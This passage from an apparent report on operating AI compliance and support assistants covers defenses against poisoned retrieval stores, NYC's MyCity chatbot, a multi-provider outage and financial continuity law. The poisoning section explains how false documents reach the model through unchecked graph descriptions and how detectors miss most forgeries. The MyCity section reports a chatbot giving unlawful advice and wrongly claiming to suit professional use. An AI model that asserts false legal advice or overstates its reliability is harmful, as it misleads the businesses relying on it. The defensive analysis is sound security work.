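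The filter's effect on clean accuracy also depended on how it calculated oddness. On an index with no false documents, the main configuration did not change clean accuracy, though the statistical uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 4.6 points, just inside the registered limit of 5. A variant that calculated oddness by comparing the passages with the results of a different graph search lost 32 points. The approved list can't have caused that loss, because every genuine passage had the same trust score. An operator that copies the filter should start with the list and add the oddness score only after testing it on ordinary questions.

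The combinations also show that adding defenses can make an assistant worse. Source filtering alone raised the share of correct answers under attack by 44 points. When answer checking was already on, adding the filter raised that share by only 15 points, because the checker kept refusing answers that the filter had made safe. A buyer should therefore ask for results from the exact combination of defenses it will use.

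### A genuine amendment missing from the approved list

An approved list can't distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has added yet. A second round of experiments tested this with a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The assistant answered 3 of the 20 correctly without the amendment in the store, 17 with it in the store but not on the list, and 16 with it in both.

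The filter seemed to have no downside only because it wasn't fully working. It kept the amendment's passages out of the prompt, but the language model that built the graph had already put the amendment's wording into the descriptions of items and links. Those descriptions don't record which document they came from, and no defense checked them. The amendment's wording reached the prompt this way for 14 of the 16 questions where He could trace it.

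False documents used the same route. With source filtering on, 5 of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value, although none of them cited a false passage. In a later run, He examined the whole prompt for two questions and found the false claim in the graph descriptions both times.

He recommends closing this route by checking documents before LightRAG indexes them, with a logged approval process and a small number of people who may add files. This would keep out any unapproved forgery, but also any genuine amendment until somebody approves it. Until then, the assistant would probably do about as well as it did without the amendment, with 3 correct answers out of 20 instead of 16 or 17. A strict approved list therefore leads to outdated answers, and the operator can limit the harm only by approving amendments quickly or by telling users that one is waiting.

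The assistant also made mistakes about which rules were in force when nobody was attacking it. On 12 September 2026, eighteen days before some amendments came into force, he asked it about versions of the guidance. With larger collections that contained those amendments, it presented a future rule as current in one of five answers. On the two questions that asked which document governs a value, it never named the right one. The test was very small, but the results suggest that an assistant should take the edition and date from the operator's records instead of letting the model work them out.

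### A detector that ranks well and still misses almost everything

Other defenses use a detector to identify false documents by their content, then remove the documents it flags. The detector's false-positive rate is as important as the refusal rate, because the assistant can't answer correctly if the detector has removed the relevant rule.

Published tests often omit the false-positive rate. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of defenses against poisoned document stores, and 12 of them didn't report this rate at the threshold the defense used. Readers of those 12 can't tell whether a defense recognized the false documents or removed nearly everything. Kumar and Sahaym suggest that a detector that misses nothing but flags more than half of the genuine documents is only a "closed door".

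One test ran TrustRAG, a published filter, with its original code. For 86 of 100 questions, false passages had taken all five places in the search results. The filter removed them, and for 84 questions it left the assistant no passages to answer from. Its 99% removal rate doesn't reflect this loss.

Even a test of how well a detector ranks documents can be misleading. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen false document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests on medical documents, their own detector achieved 95.3% on this measure. But at the threshold it used, the detector missed 98.6% of the false documents, and 94% of all the false documents in the test reached the model.

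Suppose genuine documents score around 0.01, false ones around 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector ranks nearly all false documents above genuine ones, but it flags nothing. This can happen when attackers switch to a new kind of false document, even if the operator correctly calculated the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is.

A lower threshold would have caught many of the false documents that the detector missed. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the genuine documents, the same detector missed 32.1% of the false ones. But if the search returns ten genuine passages and the errors are independent, a filter with that threshold removes at least one of them for 40% of questions, and that passage may contain the exception that changes the answer. In other tests, the detector ranked documents no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

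These figures come from small tests, with 40 questions per setting, and Kumar and Sahaym built the detector themselves. In a closely related test, a different type of model with the same inputs missed none of the false documents, so the 98.6% miss rate is not typical of detectors in general. It does show that an operator should regularly check the threshold using its own documents and some planted test files, rather than rely on a published ranking score.

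### MyCity's wrong legal advice

Compliance assistants also make mistakes that poisoning doesn't cause. In He's experiment, with source filtering on, about 4% of the answers to questions about unpoisoned rules were wrong or incomplete. If users asked 1,000 questions and 10 of them concerned a poisoned rule, then at the same rates the attacker's value would probably appear in none of the answers, while about 40 of the other answers would be wrong or incomplete.

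New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses wrong legal advice without any known attack. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners find and follow local rules. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city had promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. On 29 March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the bot gave wrong answers to ordinary questions. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and restaurants that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

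The city left the bot online, made its warnings more prominent, and now told users not to treat the bot's answers as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links provided. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The next day the bot was still giving dangerous answers. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the bot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

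Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, argued that a new technology improves only when people use it and find its faults. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible". Adams was right that real questions reveal problems that developers miss, but city staff could have asked those questions without exposing business owners to the answers. A warning also protects people poorly, because they ask such a bot to avoid reading the rules themselves.

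The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the kinds of questions the bot would accept. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it as part of a search for budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him as calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report of wrong advice, the city had taken the bot down and was directing visitors to its main website.

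The city had an option between warnings and closure. The bot already linked to official pages, so the city could have turned off the written answers in April 2024 and kept the search. Offenhartz reports that other cities typically limited their chatbots more tightly. Los Angeles, for example, carefully selected its chatbots' content and did not use large language models. A search tool would have been less convenient for a restaurant owner who wanted a quick yes or no, but it could not have generated a false answer saying that the owner may refuse cash.

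### What a restricted compliance assistant can safely offer

A compliance assistant under suspicion should stop giving verdicts and instead show the user where to find the rule. It can still do useful work if everything it shows comes from records that a false document can't change.

| What the user gets | Where it comes from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant passage, word for word, with its notes | An approved file with a matching hash | The search may miss another rule or an exception |
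| The edition, the date and whether the rule is in force | The operator's list of approved files | Someone may have entered the wrong date |
| A notice that a new document is awaiting approval | The log of submitted files | An attacker may cause unnecessary checks |
| A referral with the question and the passages attached | The operator's list of specialists | The specialist may be busy or unavailable |

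Suppose an architect asks whether an 800 mm escape stair is wide enough for 40 people in an office building. In normal operation, the assistant answers yes or no. In restricted mode, it shows the row of the official table that gives 800 mm for stairs serving up to 50 people where no other row applies. It must also show the note that the width may need to be 1,000 mm to meet the separate guidance on access. Without that note, the quotation would be accurate, but the architect could still build a stair that is too narrow. The assistant then adds the edition and date and sends the question to a fire-safety specialist.

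If a fake amendment is waiting for approval, the assistant tells the architect that an unchecked document exists but shows her none of its contents. She or the specialist can look for the amendment on the government's website, so a forgery takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. The assistant treats a genuine amendment the same way until it is approved, so the architect knows that the assistant's information may be out of date.

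When a search finds nothing, a restricted assistant should tell the user that it found no passage, and never that no rule exists. MyCity made this mistake when it told a reporter that no regulation required businesses to accept cash, because it had failed to use the law that did. The assistant should also avoid summaries and labels such as "low risk", because users will read them as verdicts.

This mode can meet the earlier condition for a useful reduced service, *d*/*B* + *r* < 1. If finding the right passage is half of the work, *d*/*B* is about 0.5. If the assistant quotes only approved files, *r* might be 0.05, for a total of 0.55. Both numbers are guesses, since He did not test such a mode. An operator could measure *d*/*B* by timing staff with and without the passages, and *r* by planting false documents and checking whether the assistant quotes any of their text.

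The restricted mode would also make answer checking more practical. When the assistant in He's paper couldn't confirm a sentence, it told the user to consult the original text. Showing that text instead would make a mistaken refusal much less inconvenient. But a checker that can't confirm three-quarters of ordinary answers would still put the assistant in restricted mode most of the time, so the operator would need to improve the checker before relying on it.

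To restore normal service after removing a false document, the operator should rebuild the whole index from approved files, because the document's wording may remain in the graph descriptions. The operator should then repeat the questions that the document affected. It should also contact users who asked about the affected rule while the document was in the store, because they may have acted on the answer.

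If an intruder may have changed the approved files or the list, even exact quotations are unsafe. The operator should switch the assistant off and send users to the official publications, which for UK building guidance are free on the government's website. Users with deadlines will also need a specialist who can answer in time.

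## Human fallback and continuity rules in regulated firms

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for part of the same few hours. None of the three companies blamed an attack, but for a business whose support bot or compliance assistant ran on one of these models, the effect was much the same as switching the assistant off for security reasons, as Salesloft did with Drift. Somebody still had to answer customers and handle documents by their deadlines. Banks and other financial firms have a legal duty to prepare for such interruptions.

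### Three AI providers down at once

The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause given by the company |
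|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | A routing error |

ChatGPT and Codex later had a second period of errors. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows a notice that stayed open until 16:55. The three failures therefore overlapped for at least 34 minutes, and perhaps much longer. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to unnamed "compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

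During the Cloudflare outage, OpenAI's API had kept working while people could not reach its website. This time the APIs of Claude and Grok failed too, so other companies' assistants that depended on them could not reach their models. Xinhua lists no API failure at OpenAI, so support bots that used its models may have kept working.

A company that had planned to switch from Claude to Grok in an emergency would have found both unavailable. Switching does work when only one provider fails. Intercom, which sells a support bot called Fin, reports in *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) that it moved to another model provider after its usual one developed a fault on 10 June 2025. The slowness and errors lasted 18 minutes. Zendesk (2025), another supplier of support software, had to wait for OpenAI to recover from an outage that same week.

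### When the route to a person fails too

None of these reports describes how the September outages affected customer service. Smaller failures at Intercom and Zendesk show what can go wrong.

At 11:18 UTC on 14 April 2026, a database fault stopped Fin from replying to customers in Intercom's US region. According to IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026), a copy of Intercom's notices, the unanswered chats went to a default inbox where staff could find them, but voice calls ended with an error message when Fin tried to transfer them to a person. Fin began answering again at 12:20, but Intercom acknowledges that handovers to support teams didn't work properly until 13:00. A monitor that checked only whether the bot was replying would have shown no fault during those 40 minutes.

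A weakened bot can also send staff more work than usual. Pingoru's *[US Hosting] Fin Performance Degradation* (2026) records such a fault in February. Staffing based on the normal number of handovers will then be too low.

Telephone support may depend on the same systems as the bot. *Service Incident October 20th 2025* (Zendesk, 2025) describes a cloud provider's outage that affected Zendesk's AI agents, phone service and part of the software that directs customers to staff. A company that relied on Zendesk for all three could have had staff available but no way to connect customers to them.

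Faults in backup settings can go unnoticed until the backup is needed. When OpenAI had problems on 19 June 2026, Zendesk's AI features became slow or returned errors for about 40 minutes. In *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026), Zendesk promised to find out why nobody phoned its on-call team. It also planned to confirm that its backup connection to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud was properly configured. A practice switch to the backup would have shown this before the outage.

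### What financial firms must keep running

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since January 2025. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under the act, so the ordinary duties on testing, incident reporting and suppliers apply to it.

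Article 11 of DORA requires firms to have continuity and recovery plans and to test them at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems in those tests. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside technology supplier to support a "critical or important function" must be able to stop using that supplier without disrupting its own business, breaking its other legal obligations or harming its service to clients.

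The definition of such a function includes work whose failure would materially impair the firm's continuing compliance with financial law. The continuity duties can therefore apply to an assistant that a bank relies on to check its payments or internal policies, even if no customer uses it.

UK rules require banks, insurers, payment firms and the largest investment firms to identify their important business services, meaning client services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each one, the firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption that can occur before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

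Suppose a bank lets customers block stolen cards through its support bot and sets a tolerance of two hours for that service. An outage as long as Claude's, 2 hours and 50 minutes, would exceed the tolerance unless customers could block their cards by phone or in the bank's app. The important service is card blocking rather than the bot, so the bank doesn't have to restore the bot within two hours. The UK rules cover an internal compliance assistant only if a service to clients depends on it, so they are narrower than DORA on this point.

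Recent supervisory guidance adds little that is binding. Shelby reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does not intend to write rules specific to AI. In May 2026, the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement urging firms to prepare for AI-enabled attacks by improving recovery and their oversight of suppliers. The statement introduced no new rules, so disregarding it is not in itself a breach, but the resilience rules behind it remain enforceable.

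Neither DORA nor the UK rules give customers a general right to speak to a person. A separate EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, Directive 2023/2673, requires member states to let consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar online tool ask for human intervention before signing a contract, and afterwards in justified cases. The national laws that implement it were due to apply from 19 June 2026. The directive does not set a maximum waiting time, so a court or regulator would have to decide whether a bank with one clerk and a queue of several hours satisfies the right.

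### Compliance deadlines during an outage

Customers can sometimes wait a day for support, but compliance work often can't wait that long because legal deadlines continue to run while the assistant is down.

A long-standing US rule, 31 CFR 1020.320, requires banks to report suspicious activity and has no general exception for software failures. A bank must report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. When a violation needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing money-laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone the authorities at once.

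According to the examination manual that US bank supervisors use, the reporting period starts when the bank knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity is reportable, not necessarily when a monitoring system raises an alert. The manual is guidance, and under it, banks should also review alerts promptly. Leaving alerts unread during an outage to gain time would go against that guidance.

How much of a delay can a team absorb? Guo and colleagues reported that analysts worked 3.1 times as efficiently with their assistant. If new cases keep arriving at the normal rate and the assistant disappears for *T* days, the team falls behind by

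$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{3.1}\right)$$

days of normal work. After an outage of a few hours, the team can catch up the same week. A 19-day loss would leave it about 13 days behind. If the bank normally files a report 20 days after detection, a case at the back of the queue would then take 33 days and miss the deadline. The 3.1 comes from analysts comparing regulations with company policies, and investigating payments may speed up less. An assistant that only doubled the team's speed would leave it 9.5 days behind, just inside the limit.

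The team can avoid some late reports by working in order of deadline instead of arrival. That requires a list of open cases that staff can read without the assistant.

If the outage counts as a major incident under DORA, the bank must also send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The people who write that notification may have lost their drafting tool in the outage.

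### Laws on stopping AI and laws on carrying on

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made one of them, Claude Fable 5, available worldwide again on 1 July, after at least some users had been without it for 19 days. Few businesses can have depended on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. The same order against an older, widely used model would have tested many companies' exit plans.

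Perez argues that lawmakers treat stopping an AI system as a matter of installing a switch, when the harder questions are who may use it, on what evidence, and what happens next. He surveys forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can halt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

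Among other reforms, Perez proposes fallbacks that don't depend on AI. The AI Act's stop requirement does not mandate such fallbacks for essential services. It concerns bringing the system to a safe state, and a bank's chatbot could be in a safe state while every customer is left without help.

The continuity rules in DORA and the UK regime require important financial work to continue or recover whatever technology supports it, so they cover the loss of an AI model. Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires continuity measures in sectors such as energy, transport and health. The law therefore does not let essential services stop whenever their AI does.

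But none of these texts specifically requires a route without AI, so a bank could argue that planning to switch to a second model meets its duty. That argument would have looked fairly strong before September 2026. Since then, the failure of three providers on one morning has become plausible, and a bank whose only backup is a second model has to explain what it would do if both failed. A second model also would not help with a poisoned document store or leaked passwords, because it would use the same documents and connections.

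### When a fallback exists only on paper

Many continuity plans list human staff as the backup. Shelby argues that a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". The staff must be on duty, still know how to do the work without AI, and practise often enough to stay competent. A firm that has closed its manual process or let it decay has no working fallback.

Shelby proposes classifying each AI component by two properties. The first is how critical it is to an important service. The second is how easily the firm could manage without it:

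- A substitutable component has an alternative model or supplier that the firm could adopt in acceptable time.
- A degradable component can give way to a reduced or manual process within the impact tolerance.
- An irreducible component has no workable fallback, so losing it means losing the service.

A support bot backed by a contact center that can handle the volume is critical but degradable. If the company later cuts the contact center to save money, the bot becomes irreducible even though its software hasn't changed. The same happens when a bank replaces its old transaction-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model and deletes the rules. If the bank kept a maintained copy of the rules, it could go back to using them.

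The framework also covers assistants that fail without going offline. A model can keep replying on time while its answers get worse, and a firm that measures its tolerance only in hours would record no disruption. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a service may become before the firm treats it as failed. For a compliance assistant, the firm could test it every hour on a fixed set of questions with known answers and move to manual review if it gets too many wrong.

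The proposal is conceptual, and its three examples are invented. It also divides fallbacks too sharply into genuine and fictional ones. Ten clerks can't replace a bot that handles thousands of conversations, but they may be able to help everyone who is locked out of an account. A firm needs to know how much of the work its staff can take over, and for how long.

### The staffing calculation

The retailer's detector flags about 109 of 10,000 daily conversations. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on each flagged conversation, the work takes about 27 staff hours a day. If clerks handled all 10,000, they would need 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts.

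The smaller figure still understates the number of people the retailer has to pay. Alerts arrive at random, on average 4.5 an hour around the clock, and one clerk can handle only four. With a single clerk on duty, the queue would keep growing. The average wait *W* with *c* clerks follows from a formula that call centers have long used, called Erlang C:

$$W = \frac{P\,s}{c-a}, \qquad P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

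Here *s* is the average time per conversation, *a* is the average number of clerks the work would keep busy (1.14 for 109 alerts), and *P* is the chance that a customer finds every clerk busy. The formula assumes that conversations vary in length and that nobody gives up waiting. If attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of conversations, the detector raises 189 alerts a day instead of 109.

| Clerks on duty at all times | Average wait, 109 alerts a day | Average wait, 189 alerts a day |
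|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 7 minutes | Almost 8 hours |
| 3 | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

Keeping two clerks on duty at all times takes 48 paid hours a day for 27 hours of work. The spare time keeps waits short. When attacks become more common, the same two clerks are busy 98% of the time and the queue grows. The average wait would take weeks to reach eight hours, but waits of an hour or more would be common within a day. A third clerk would prevent this.

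A handover with a seven-minute wait is a reduced service, but a wait of several hours effectively blocks the customer. The retailer should therefore monitor the queue and change its response when the queue grows. If the clerks fall behind, the bot can keep answering questions in flagged chats and ask for a code before giving a refund, so that only customers who can't enter one need a person.

Attackers can also fill the queue on purpose. Sending 200 messages a day written to set off the detector takes almost no effort, but clerks would need 50 hours to read them. If clerks served customers in order of arrival, honest customers would wait behind the fake ones. Customers who have already proved their identity should go first, and the rest should get the reduced service while they wait.

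### Who gets a clerk during an outage

Suppose the retailer's bot runs only on Claude and goes down for 170 minutes, as Claude did on 3 September. If conversations arrive evenly, about 1,180 customers will try to use it, enough for 295 hours of clerks' work. Ten clerks could help 113 of them. Using the earlier mix of requests, the retailer could divide the work like this:

| Request | Customers in 170 minutes | What replaces the bot |
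|---|---|---|
| General question | 472 | Help pages |
| Order status | 472 | The order page on the website |
| Password reset | 47 | A clerk, first in the queue |
| Change of delivery address | 71 | A clerk, before the parcel leaves |
| Refund | 59 | A form that records the request for later |
| Account details | 59 | The account page, after login |

The ten clerks could handle about 113 of the 118 password resets and address changes. Most other customers would use ordinary web pages, which need no language model and no extra staff. This works only if the pages are easy to find and run on systems that keep working during the outage. A retailer that had replaced its order page with the chatbot would add 472 people to the queue.

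Someone who can't fool the bot may wait for an outage, then phone and claim to have lost access to their e-mail address, hoping that a rushed clerk will skip the identity check. Clerks should follow the same limits as the bot, such as sending refunds only to the original card and reset links only to the address on file, unless a supervisor approves an exception.

After the bot recovers, it can take back customers who are still waiting for simple answers. Intercom did something similar in April, when it had Fin retry pending conversations that staff had not already handled. The retailer should exclude flagged conversations from that retry so that the outage doesn't end the restrictions on them.

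### The cost of idle staff

Companies adopt support bots largely to need fewer people, so paying clerks to stand by removes much of the benefit. At 25 euros an hour, keeping ten clerks on duty around the clock would cost the retailer 6,000 euros a day, or about 2.2 million a year. At the earlier price of 10 euros per blocked customer, helping 113 people during the outage saves only 1,130 euros, so the retailer would need about five such outages a day to break even. Even at 100 euros per customer, it would need one about every two days.

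In a promotional article on ITWeb, the South African telecoms company Backspace concedes that a large enough support team is a significant expense but argues that it helps to keep customers. Backspace, which sells phone services, gives no figures. The argument may hold for staff who talk to customers every day, but it is weak for staff who work only when the bot fails.

The retailer can reduce the cost by training staff who already do other work, such as those in its shops or returns department. If 30 of them each spent 16 hours a year on training and practice, at the same wage, it would cost 12,000 euros a year. Their normal work would wait during an outage. The retailer could also hire an outside call center, but when several AI providers fail together, the center's other clients will want the same clerks.

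For a bank, the comparison is different because an impact tolerance works like the ceilings in RADE. The bank can choose the cheapest way to stay within the tolerance, but it can't exceed it to save wages. If customers must always be able to block a stolen card within two hours, the bank has to pay for whatever makes that possible. Most customers may be able to use a button in the bank's app that works without AI, and clerks could then help those who have also lost their phone.

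### Practising without the assistant

The easiest way to test a fallback is to use it when nothing is wrong. The retailer could send a tenth of its conversations to staff for an hour on an ordinary weekday. That would be about 42 conversations, enough to occupy ten or eleven clerks if each conversation takes the 15 minutes guessed in the calculation. The retailer would learn how long each conversation actually takes, how many clerks answer, and whether they can see the orders.

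The drill should test the handover separately from the bot. In April, Fin was answering customers while its route to staff was broken, so the retailer should place test calls that ask for a person and check that one picks up. It should also turn off any AI tools the clerks use to find or draft answers, since these may fail at the same time as the bot. The retailer should keep phone numbers for on-call staff outside the affected systems.

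In compliance work, the main risk is that analysts lose the skill of investigating cases without the assistant. An analyst who has spent two years approving its drafts may be slow to investigate a suspicious payment alone, and a new colleague may never have done it. A bank could have its analysts complete a small random sample of cases each month without the assistant, then compare the results and the time taken. If a case takes five times as long by hand, losing the assistant for 19 days would leave the team about 15 days behind instead of 13. On a 20-day schedule, the team would start missing the 30-day deadline after about 12.5 days without the assistant, so the bank would have to bring in more analysts before then.
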